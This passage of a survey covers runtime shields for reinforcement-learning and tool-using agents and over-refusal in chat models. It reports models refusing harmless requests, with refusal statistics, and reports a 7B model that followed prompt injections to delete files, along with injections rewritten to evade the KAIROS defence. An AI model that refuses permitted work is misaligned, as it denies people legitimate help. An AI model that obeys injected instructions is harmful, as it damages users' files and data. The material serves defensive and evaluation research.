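Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks: walking down a slippery corridor past a pit, delivering goods by drone on a small map and on a large one, and managing the power of a battery-powered device. In each task, a greedy agent pursued reward and ignored safety, a timid agent preferred safe actions, and a random agent was equally likely to choose any action. The table shows the share of the agents' proposed actions that each shield allowed.

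| Task and agent | Threshold | Harm without a shield | Classical shield | Online | Offline | Harm with offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 20% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 20.4% | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| Corridor, greedy | 5% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Corridor, random | 20% | 73.3% | 11.6% | 19.0% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
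| Large drone map, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 20.0% |
| Small drone map, random | 20% | 96.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Power management, timid | 20% | 6.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 0% |

The largest gain came in the corridor at a threshold of 20%. The greedy agent's own risk there was only 12.5%, already below the threshold, so a maximally permissive shield would have blocked nothing. The classical shield blocked 98% of its actions. At a threshold of 10%, the agent was too risky without a shield, and the gain was much smaller. At 5% there was no gain, probably because even the least risky of the agent's proposals would have exceeded the threshold.

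The extra freedom can also make harm much more likely. In the corridor, the offline shield let the random agent take about 10 percentage points more of its proposed actions than the classical shield did, but the probability of harm rose from zero to 20%, the most the designer had accepted. An agent that acts at random gains little in return for that added risk.

On the small drone map, the random agent gained nothing, probably because it rarely repeats the same sequence of moves and the shield allows actions only for the exact histories it has recorded. A memoryless version of the shield allowed the same agent 81.2% of its actions, with a 2.7% probability of harm. But ignoring the history can also reduce an agent's freedom. In the corridor at 20%, the memoryless shield allowed the greedy agent 73.5% of its actions, compared with 96.8% for the offline shield.

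The additive delta-shield sometimes did better than the sound shields. On the large drone map, it allowed 91.5% of the greedy agent's actions, and the probability of harm was 13.9%, within the 20% threshold. In power management, though, it allowed all of the greedy agent's actions, and the probability of harm was 47.9%. A designer using it would have to measure the total risk separately for every agent.

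In most of the tests at 20%, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. The online shield could process at least 700 proposals per second on one processor core, so speed was not a serious obstacle. All of these shields require the designer to know the exact probabilities in the model, which is a much greater obstacle.

### Deciding which risks are worth allowing

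Dräger and colleagues use penalties, rather than the order of events, to choose between saturated shields. Their method, permissive controller synthesis, finds the sound constraint with the lowest total penalty for blocked actions. If blocking the risky action has a penalty of 5 on the left and 1 on the right, the best constraint allows it on the left. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the constraint only has to have the lowest penalty and may still block some safe policies.

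In one example, a robot has to reach its goal in at most five moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. The best constraint blocks only one action, a move north from one location. If the robot may take 16 moves on average, the constraint doesn't need to block anything.

Finding the best constraint is NP-hard. The proof uses the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. When the requirement is a limit on risk, each risky action that the constraint allows uses up part of that limit, just as each item uses up part of the weight limit. Dräger and colleagues solve the problem by mixed-integer linear programming, with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. The solver finds a series of sound constraints, each more permissive than the last, so a designer can stop early and still have a sound one.

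Dräger and colleagues also consider constraints that block actions with some probability. Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns nothing, and the average must be at least 0.5. A fixed constraint has to block the worthless action every time, but a random one can block it half the time, which halves the penalty. But there may be no optimal random constraint. If an agent must eventually leave a state, it is enough to have a small probability at each step that staying is blocked. The designer can always make that probability smaller, but at zero the agent could stay forever. The same problem arose with the robot at the dock, which could always wait once more before delivering.

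These constraints depend only on the current state. Heck and colleagues note that for agents that do not choose at random, such a constraint is essentially a memoryless shield. It can therefore reduce the agent's freedom in the same way their memoryless shield did in the corridor.

### An agent that declares how it will divide its risk

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a shield that admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. Heck and colleagues proved this impossible for shields that receive less information. Here, the agent has to declare in advance how much risk it reserves for each situation it might reach.

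Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea for processes with known probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a risk budget of ν.
2. Whenever it proposes an action, it also declares a budget for each state that might come next.
3. No declared budget may be lower than V, the lowest achievable risk in that state. A bad state therefore always has a budget of 1.
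4. The average of the declared budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed the current budget.
5. After the move, the budget declared for the new state becomes the current one.

This makes the shield sound, whatever the agent declares. The average budget starts at ν and can never rise. Since a bad state has a budget of 1 and no budget is negative, the average is at least the probability of harm, so that probability cannot exceed ν.

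In the example with two branches, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5, and the budgets it declares for left and right may average at most 0.5. An agent that is risky only on the left declares 1 for the left and 0 for the right, and the shield allows its plan. An agent that is risky only on the right does the reverse. An agent that is risky on both would have to declare 1 for each, which the shield would reject. By the time the coin lands, the agent has already committed to a budget for the branch it will not visit. Heck and colleagues' shields lack this information.

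The same approach works for any safe policy if V is exact. The agent can declare its own probability of harm from each possible next state. These probabilities average to its current probability of harm, which is within the budget.

So "admissible" has a weaker meaning here than in the impossibility theorem. It means only that some set of declarations would get a safe policy past the shield, which can still restrict a safe agent that makes other declarations. For example, if an agent that is risky only on the left declared 0.5 for each branch, the shield would not let it take the risky action with certainty, although its policy is safe. An agent trained together with the shield can learn to declare its budgets well. For a finished agent that only proposes actions, somebody would have to work out its risk on every branch and declare the budgets for it, or the impossibility theorem would still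 apply.

The formal theorem in the 2026 paper is about reward rather than about the set of policies. For every safe policy, there is one that complies with the shield and earns nearly as much. The possible loss depends on how accurately the designer has computed V. If the largest error is e, and the threshold exceeds the computed lowest risk at the start by m, the loss is at most

2B · e / (e + m)

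where B is a bound on the total reward. With an error of 0.001 and a margin of 0.05, this is about 4% of B. With an exact V, the loss is zero. If the shield works with a simplified description of the states, the theorem also requires that the simplified history determine the full one. Otherwise a safe policy might behave differently in two situations that look the same to the shield.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the 2025 version on a version of Pac-Man and several smaller tasks. In one task, an agent on a grid had to get past lava with at most a 1% chance of falling in, and each move had a 4% chance of going in the wrong direction. The shortest route was too risky, so the agent had to learn to cross a bridge. Shielded agents stayed safe throughout training in every task, and they earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods that adjust the learning process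 instead of blocking actions. Shielded agents generally learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded ones, and much more slowly in the lava tasks, where the safety requirement ruled out the obvious route.

The 2026 version uses sampled moves to estimate a range for each probability, then applies the budget rule to the worst values in those ranges. Narrow ranges can require a lot of data. If an action has never led to a bad state in 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval for its risk still extends to 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without harm, it extends to only 0.04%. If the threshold were 1% and the agent had to take this action, the smaller sample would not be enough to produce a shield.

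Hamel-De le Court and colleagues saw this effect in tests with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. In a difficult version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield. Slightly larger samples gave shields that were much safer than necessary and reduced the agent's reward. As the samples grew, the reward approached the level possible under a shield built from the true probabilities.

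The researchers also tested a shield that used the best estimate of each probability and ignored the uncertainty. It often allowed more reward, but it frequently exceeded the risk threshold with small and medium samples. The shields based on ranges met the threshold in the tests. Each test used only 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to confirm a small probability of harm, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests. The proof depends on the true probabilities lying within the estimated ranges, which the researchers set to hold with 95% confidence.

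## A shield for software agents that call tools

A software agent built around a language model calls tools and reads their results until it finishes a task. It cannot undo some of these calls, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. Heck and colleagues' shields require the exact probabilities of what might follow each action, which nobody has for a software agent. But operators usually have logs of earlier runs. Baheri and Wei use such logs to build a shield that limits the probability of irreversible harm during a task, whichever language model the agent uses.

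### Turning transcripts into states

A language model can base its next call on the whole transcript, and the number of possible transcripts is unlimited. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a state made up of a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether it is inside a protected directory. The actions are types of tool call. If an argument matters for safety, the engineer splits the type, so that deleting in a protected directory and deleting elsewhere become separate actions. One action, HALT, ends the run and hands control to a human. The result is a small Markov decision process.

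The method rests on four assumptions:

- Given the current state and action, the rest of the transcript gives no further information about the next state.
- Harm is permanent, so a run that reaches an unsafe state stays there.
- The agent can always halt, and halting is always safe.
- The probabilities depend only on the state and the action, not on which model chose the action.

The last assumption lets one certificate cover every model. It is plausible for a file system, which carries out a deletion the same way whoever requests it, but not for an environment that adapts to the agent's identity. The engineer also has to list every state that could follow each action. Including extra states only makes the shield stricter, but leaving one out breaks the guarantee.

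The first assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Baheri and Wei test it by checking whether the previous state helps to predict the next one. In their file sandbox, they found no dependence on the previous state in any of the 15 state-action pairs with enough data. When they removed the fact recording whether the agent has received confirmation, they found dependence in four of seven pairs. The test can expose a bad choice of facts, but it cannot prove a choice is good. Baheri and Wei also prove that if hidden history shifts the next-state probabilities by at most η in total, the risk bound over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. In a ten-step task, an η of 0.01 can add five percentage points to the bound, which is the whole risk budget in the sandbox.

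### A risk bound from logs

For each state and action, the logs show how often each next state followed. Like Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, Baheri and Wei surround each estimate with a set of plausible values, here called a *confidence set*. It contains every distribution over the listed next states whose differences from the estimate add up to at most

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

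In this formula, n is the number of logged outcomes for the pair, k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the sets omits the true distribution. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, with R = 50 and δ = 5%. If all 100 logged uses were harmless, the shield must still assume that harm could occur in up to 19.5% of cases. After 4,000 harmless uses, the figure is 3.1%. If the log contains too few uses of an action, the set for that action includes every distribution over the listed next states.

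The worst-case risk with t steps left is then

V̄ₜ(s) = max over a in D(s) of [ max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · V̄ₜ₋₁(s′) ]

where D(s) is the set of permitted actions and C(s, a) is the confidence set. V̄ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. The outer maximum covers the worst choice that any model could make, and the inner one covers the worst probabilities that the logs leave open. With confidence 1 − δ, no model behind the shield has a higher risk than this, even a hostile one.

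The algorithm that builds the shield starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the bound at the starting state is within the budget. It generally picks the removal that reduces risk most for the usefulness lost, giving priority to removals that keep the goal reachable. It always ends with a certified shield, because in the worst case it removes everything except HALT. But a different sequence of removals might have left the agent more freedom, and Baheri and Wei state that "optimality is not claimed". Their shield is sound under the assumptions, at the chosen confidence, but nobody has shown that it is maximally permissive.

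### How much the shield forbids

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells, where an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one around a block of nine unsafe cells. Each move had a 16% chance of slipping, and the risk budget was 10%. From 12,000 logged episodes, the algorithm built a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%. Because the grid's true probabilities were known, they could also calculate the exact worst-case risk, which was 0.9%. The shield forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs in states where the agent could still act.

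Part of this strictness comes from discarded data. How often a pair appears in a log depends on what happened earlier in the same runs, so an ordinary confidence bound is not valid for the raw counts. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by fixing the number of outcomes they use per pair before looking at the log and ignoring any surplus. If they could have used all the data, the shield would have forbidden 25.5% of the pairs.

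The second test was a file-system sandbox. The state recorded whether the agent was in the protected directory, could write, had confirmation and had already issued a destructive call. The agent had to make an authorised change to production files after getting confirmation. It could do harm by changing production files without confirmation, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from a competent scripted agent that never did either. The table compares five shields built from the same logs.

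| Shield | Pairs forbidden, of 96 | Harm with an adversary | Success of the competent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | 80.2% | 0% | 99% |
| Bayesian intervals | 8.3% | 0% | 99% |
| Trusts the estimated probabilities | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Certified for the logging agent only | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Baheri and Wei's | 4.2% | 0% | 99% |

The shield that treats its estimates as exact gives unseen harm a probability of zero, so it forbids nothing and an adversary causes harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treats an unseen action as completely uncertain, but forbids it only if one of the listed next states could lead to harm. The low figure of 4.2%, or about four pairs, therefore depends on both the logs and the engineer's knowledge of what each tool can do.

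Forbidding 80.2% of pairs did not hurt the competent agent, because the logs recorded that agent's habits. The extra restrictions would affect an agent that works differently. Baheri and Wei tested their language models only with no shield and with their own shield, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Blocking with a second attempt

Baheri and Wei next put seven controllers behind the sandbox shield without refitting it. One was the scripted agent, and the others were three small Qwen2.5 language models, each at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, a file contained a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in content the agent will read. If a model proposed a forbidden call, the shield blocked it and prompted the model again, halting the run after the fourth block in a row.

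No controller caused harm in any of the 1,050 shielded episodes. The table shows five of the seven.

| Controller | Harm without the shield | Success without | Success with | Blocked calls per 100 executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5B model | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3B model | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7B model | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
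| 7B model, more random | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

The less random 7B model followed the injected instruction and caused harm in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. When turned on, the shield blocked only the 39 injected deletions, and the model's success rate did not change.

The 3B model did much better with the shield. It tended to raise its own permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and prompted the model again, the model sought the confirmation it had skipped. Halting at the first forbidden call would have been just as safe but would have prevented this recovery. The less random 1.5B model always started with the same forbidden call and never completed the task.

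These results are strong, but they come from a small sandbox whose harms the engineers had already described. Even with no harm in 150 episodes, the harm rate for any one controller could be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. The certificate also covers stronger models, but they may be more likely to find harmful uses of a call that the engineer classified as harmless.

Letting the agent try again after a blocked call does not weaken the certificate, because the blocked call changes nothing in the environment and the bound already covers every permitted action. Retries are riskier when a fallible classifier decides what to block. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful calls and attempts are independent, at least one of three harmful attempts gets through about 14% of the time.

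Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a classifier in this way. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that many developers had switched off all permission checks because constant approval requests disrupted their work. In auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on several plans in August 2026, a classifier checks each call and blocks those it classifies as risky. Claude then looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may let some risky actions through and block some harmless ones.

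Logs from an agent without a gate aren't enough to predict how it will respond to being blocked. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves this with two systems that behave identically until the gate first blocks a call. One then ends safely, and the other proposes a new violation. Ray also reran a small agent for 949 episodes with each of two gates. The stricter gate blocked 78% of calls and cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of episodes, but task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With the lighter gate, which blocked 12% of calls, task success fell only to 24.3%, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of episodes. Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. Baheri and Wei's bound still holds when an agent reacts to being blocked, because it covers every possible policy, but it does not predict how useful the agent will be.

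### Least privilege

Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting everything, but computer security has long favoured starting by permitting nothing. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle of *least privilege* in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user has only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also recommended listing what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. Somebody soon notices an omission from a list of permissions because the system refuses a legitimate request, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed in normal use because the system allows what it should have forbidden.

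Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a downloads folder, and the designer has listed only one harm, losing the only copy of a file. The maximally permissive rule for a delete tool is then "delete only with a backup", as in the disk-cleaning example. A least-privilege rule would be "delete only in the downloads folder". The table applies both rules to four files.

| File the agent tries to delete | Would deletion do harm? | Delete only with a backup | Delete only in the downloads folder |
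|---|---|---|---|
| Old installer in downloads, backed up | no | allows | allows |
| Only copy of a contract, in downloads | yes, a listed harm | blocks | allows |
| Settings file of a running service, backed up | yes, an unlisted harm | allows | blocks |
| Old installer on another drive, backed up | no | allows | blocks |

Deleting the settings file takes the service offline even though a backup exists. The designer didn't foresee this, so the permissive rule allows the deletion. The least-privilege rule blocks it because the task doesn't involve that file, whether or not anyone foresaw the harm. Least privilege is therefore safer outside the task when the list of harms is incomplete. Inside the task it offers no protection, so the agent can delete the only copy of the contract. Applying both rules blocks both harmful deletions. The only harmless deletion they block is that of the installer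 on the other drive, which nobody had asked the agent to delete.

This is also a reason not to dismiss the sandbox rule that forbade 80.2% of pairs. It works like a crude version of least privilege, since it permits only what a competent agent has often done. Most of its restrictions were not needed to prevent the harms on Baheri and Wei's list, but some might have prevented other harms.

There may be no single least set of permissions for a task. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the tables in which Microsoft and Google list which permissions authorise which operations. About 30% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contained another. For Google's resource tasks, the figure was 3.2%. For example, an agent that has to read the description of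 a project in BigQuery, Google's data service, can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, including many that change data, while the other covers 565 operations but is Google's read-only credential.

This resembles the impossibility theorem for permissive shields, but here the cause is the set of permissions vendors offer. If two permissions are each sufficient for a task, the operations they share include everything the task needs, so a vendor could offer a smaller permission covering only those operations. Until vendors do, someone has to choose among the existing permissions. Xu had six frontier models choose from lists that mixed minimal permissions with larger ones, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as narrow as the one chosen on all four of Xu's measures of risk and narrower on at least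 one.

### What permission systems cost in completed tasks

*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), applies least privilege to each tool call. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an error message so that the agent can try something else. As the agent learns more, the language model proposes changes to the rules. A logic solver checks whether each change permits anything new. Changes that permit nothing new take effect automatically, and somebody has to approve the rest. In tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

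The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) controls the flow of data. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted content, so the content cannot change the sequence of steps. It also restricts where the program may send data.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compares both systems with its own on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as office work and banking, and 629 prompt-injection cases. The paper tests three agent models, and the table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

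| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.7% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| Progent | 78.2% | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 40.7% | 0.2% |
| KAIROS | 85.1% | 69.5% | 2.7% |

Without an attack, Progent lowered task completion by 4.5 percentage points and CaMeL by 44.7. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They also had no human to approve blocked actions, which probably disadvantaged systems designed to ask for approval. Other tests show a similar pattern. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that Progent completed 60.8% of the tasks without an attack and CaMeL 29.9%, while attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Progent and 0% against CaMeL. In Shi and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved task success, even though they approved every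 proposed expansion automatically.

Least privilege interferes more with useful work when an agent discovers what a task requires only as it goes along. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such open-ended tasks, an agent defended by Progent completed 5.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations of least privilege should count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

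### Waiting before deciding

Baheri and Wei's shield and Progent both must allow or block each call before it takes effect. Ray proves what such a gate can enforce if its yes-or-no questions are always answered correctly. It can block every violation without interfering with compliant runs only if each violation happens at a definite step and the gate can determine from the history whether the next call would be that step. For example, it can enforce a spending limit, but not a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it can't reverse a payment, and blocking one would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm it.

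Many questions, such as whether an email contains personal data, have no certain answer, so a gate has to rely on a fallible judge. Keeping missed violations low can then require blocking many acceptable requests. Ray set the blocking thresholds of 23 language-model judges using labelled examples. To hold missed violations to 5%, every judge had to block everything. At a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of the acceptable requests. The 5% result is probably due mostly to the small calibration sets rather than the judges, because each set contained only 17 or 18 violations and the standard method needs at least 19 to certify 5% without blocking everything.

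Hempel and colleagues avoid some of these early decisions by holding back doubtful actions. Their system, KAIROS, runs the agent in a virtual machine and lets clearly authorised actions through. It applies doubtful file changes to a copy and delays doubtful outgoing messages, while the agent continues as if they had succeeded. A separate language model decides whether to allow them after seeing what the agent does next. For example, installing a script may be an ordinary part of setting up a project or the first step of an attack. If the script later tries to send out a secret key, KAIROS discards the script before it reaches the user's real files.

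When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS immediately refuse every doubtful action, the share of attack-free tasks it completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. The rate of successful attacks changed by no more than the ordinary variation between runs, so the extra refusals did not measurably improve safety in this test.

KAIROS can't put off its decision about a request when the agent needs the real answer. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of the open-ended tasks with KAIROS and 55.5% with no defense, partly because later steps depended on actions KAIROS was still holding. The separate model can also make mistakes. When an attacker rewrote the injections over several rounds to get past KAIROS, 8.8% succeeded.

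### When stopping is not safe

Baheri and Wei assume that halting is always safe. That is reasonable for many file operations, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that stops steering a car may cause a crash. In such cases, a guardrail has to supply a safe action instead of just refusing the proposed one.

*From Refusal to Recovery* tests a guardrail that does this, called ReGuard. It is a language model with one billion parameters, trained in simulation to predict whether an action will lead to harm later and to choose a safer one. When it controlled a simulated car using only text descriptions of the road, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 85.2% for a comparison guardrail given the car's exact position, and 39.5% for GPT-5 prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 was also far too strict, rejecting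 94% of the actions after which the car could still have been kept safe, whereas ReGuard rejected 1%.

The researchers also tested a guardrail that could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended as soon as the guardrail intervened, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The car reached its goal no more often with this guardrail than without one, while ReGuard improved the success rate of all three driving models tested.

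ReGuard has no certificate like Baheri and Wei's. It also overestimates its ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not. In a shopping task, where the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, but so did GPT-4o without special training. ReGuard's training also requires a simulator that reliably shows when harm has occurred, and many tasks given to software agents have no such simulator.

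## Refusal training and safe completions in chat models

Chat models mostly produce text, and no simulator can show whether a paragraph will lead to harm. Developers therefore train the model itself to decline harmful requests. This constraint is part of the same network that writes the answers, so developers cannot inspect what it forbids as an engineer can with a supervisor or a shield. They have to test which requests the model refuses.

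### How a model learns to refuse too much

In basic refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. They then adjust the model's weights to make the paired responses more likely. Reinforcement learning usually follows. People or other models score the model's new answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more common.

In such examples, verbs like "kill", "destroy" and "attack" occur mostly in harmful requests. A model can therefore fit the examples well by refusing any request that contains these words, without learning what makes a request harmful. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a shortcut from the word to the refusal. Their example is a question about how to kill a background process, which means stopping a computer program.

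Training doesn't penalize a model for refusing every request that contains alarming words unless the examples include harmless requests with such words. Even then, the model can keep using this shortcut, for reasons that researchers have begun to find by studying the inner workings of models.

### Requests that only sound dangerous

*XSTest* (2023) was the first test set made for this problem. It has 250 safe requests in ten categories, all written by hand to resemble unsafe ones, and a contrasting set of unsafe requests. One of the safe questions is how to blow up a balloon. One setup of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, replied that questions like this were not meaningful. The paper attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to particular words.

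The test needs both safe and unsafe requests, because a model could get a perfect score on the safe ones by answering everything or on the unsafe ones by refusing everything.

OR-Bench, published in 2024, applied the same idea to 80,000 requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench* that, across the 32 models tested on OR-Bench, the safer ones also tended to refuse more of the acceptable requests. Researchers often use OR-Bench's hard subset of 1,319 requests.

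These tests use labels instead of a definition of harm, so if a harmful request is mislabeled as safe, a justified refusal counts as a false positive. Even with correct labels, a refusal rate does not show which refusals the developer could safely have avoided.

A single refusal rate can also rank models incorrectly. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. In one set, each request is for a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a human protein in the benign version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

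Youden's J, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, measures how well a model tells the versions apart. A model that refuses half the requests of each version has a refusal rate of 50% and a J of 0, while one that refuses exactly the dual-use requests has a refusal rate of 33% and a J of 1. The highest J in the test was 0.787, for xAI's Grok 4.20, which ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions of the model and was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

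But J depends on labels too. The dual-use label came from official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, but a protein that binds to a toxin could be an antidote. A high J therefore shows that a model's refusals follow those lists, not necessarily that they prevent harm.

### Refusal rates in 2026

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) put thousands of test requests to six models in August 2026. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The table shows results for the three largest models and, for Claude Opus 5, separates refusals that the model wrote from requests that Anthropic's external classifier stopped.

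| Test set | Opus 5, model refused | Opus 5, classifier blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, model refused | Gemini 3.1 Pro, model refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, acceptable | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench hard subset, acceptable | 6.2% | 17.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject, acceptable | 15.7% | 13.0% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful | 80.8% | 16.3% | 82.1% | 97.4% |
| HarmBench, harmful | 59.7% | 34.6% | 71.2% | 91.6% |

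Models have nearly solved the original test, but not the newer ones. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Opus 5 itself refused fewer acceptable requests than the OpenAI and Google models. But when the classifier's blocks are counted, Opus 5 users would have been turned away most often, in 23.6% of cases. OpenAI's and Google's systems blocked far fewer requests this way.

In the lower rows, not refusing a harmful request does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer, because the judges could also label a response as partial or as a request for clarification.

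Alarming words are probably no longer the main cause of refusals in models like these. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The model stopped refusing in 263 of them. The refusals therefore seem to have depended mostly on the kind of output requested. Refusing on that basis is closer to judging harm, but users with a good reason to want the instructions can still be refused.

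Refusals are also much rarer in ordinary use than in tests made up of difficult cases. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu.

### Correcting the first words of an answer

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined these probabilities when the small open model Qwen3-8B refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. The refusal began with "I", which had a probability of 60.8%. "Kill" and "Sure", which could have begun a helpful answer, had probabilities of only 0.87% and 0.41%.

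Their method, adaptive contrastive decoding, changes these probabilities without retraining the model. It works as follows for each of the first few tokens:

1. Run the model on the request alone, and again with the added instruction "Please refuse to answer me!"
2. Subtract the first set of token scores from the second. The tokens that gain most are those typical of a refusal.
3. Find the most likely token under the added instruction, and check whether it is also the most likely one without it.
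4. If it is, and the model is nearly as confident without the instruction as with it, make the refusal tokens more likely. Otherwise, make them less likely.

The third step distinguishes the two kinds of request. The model tends to refuse a malicious request in much the same words with or without the instruction, but its two responses usually differ when a harmless request merely sounds bad. In the *Call of Duty* example, the correction raised the probability of "Kill" to 90.3% and of "Sure" to 9.7%.

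The table shows the share of requests that three open models refused. The malicious column for each model is an average over three test sets.

| Method | Llama3-8B, OR-Bench | Llama3-8B, malicious | Gemma2-9B, OR-Bench | Gemma2-9B, malicious | Qwen3-8B, OR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 99.3% | 78.7% | 99.7% | 30.6% | 99.4% |
| Added prompt | 93.0% | 98.7% | 74.6% | 99.2% | 53.8% | 99.5% |
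| Always suppress refusal | 37.2% | 91.5% | 69.1% | 94.5% | 18.2% | 93.4% |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | 30.9% | 99.1% | 62.6% | 99.9% | 16.7% | 99.7% |

Other researchers had designed the added prompt to reduce over-refusal, but on Llama3-8B it raised the refusal rate for OR-Bench's acceptable requests to 93.0% and slightly lowered the rate for malicious ones. Adaptive contrastive decoding cut over-refusals by more than half and left refusals of malicious requests almost unchanged, while taking about 2% more time per token.

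A large share of Llama3-8B's refusals were therefore unnecessary, at least for preventing harmful answers to the malicious requests in these tests, which came from standard lists. A disguised harmful request might make the two runs differ, and the method would then make a refusal less likely. The remaining 30.9% may include refusals that no method could remove safely, but the test cannot identify them.

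### Where the push towards refusal comes from

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of over-refusal in training. They asked why a model still refuses harmless requests after training on such requests paired with correct, helpful answers.

Their explanation uses *gradients*. The gradient of a training example is a list of numbers showing how its error changes as each of the model's weights changes, and training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Take a harmless request that sounds dangerous, and let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of the helpful answer. A small training step on harmful examples changes m by about

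Δm ≈ η · (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

Here η is the step size and g_harm is the average gradient of the harmful examples. For the harmless request, g_refuse is the gradient when the target is a refusal, and g_help is the gradient when the target is the helpful answer. If g_harm resembles g_refuse more than g_help, the step makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless request. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful examples also had very similar gradients, so their effects added up, while the gradients of the harmless examples were more scattered.

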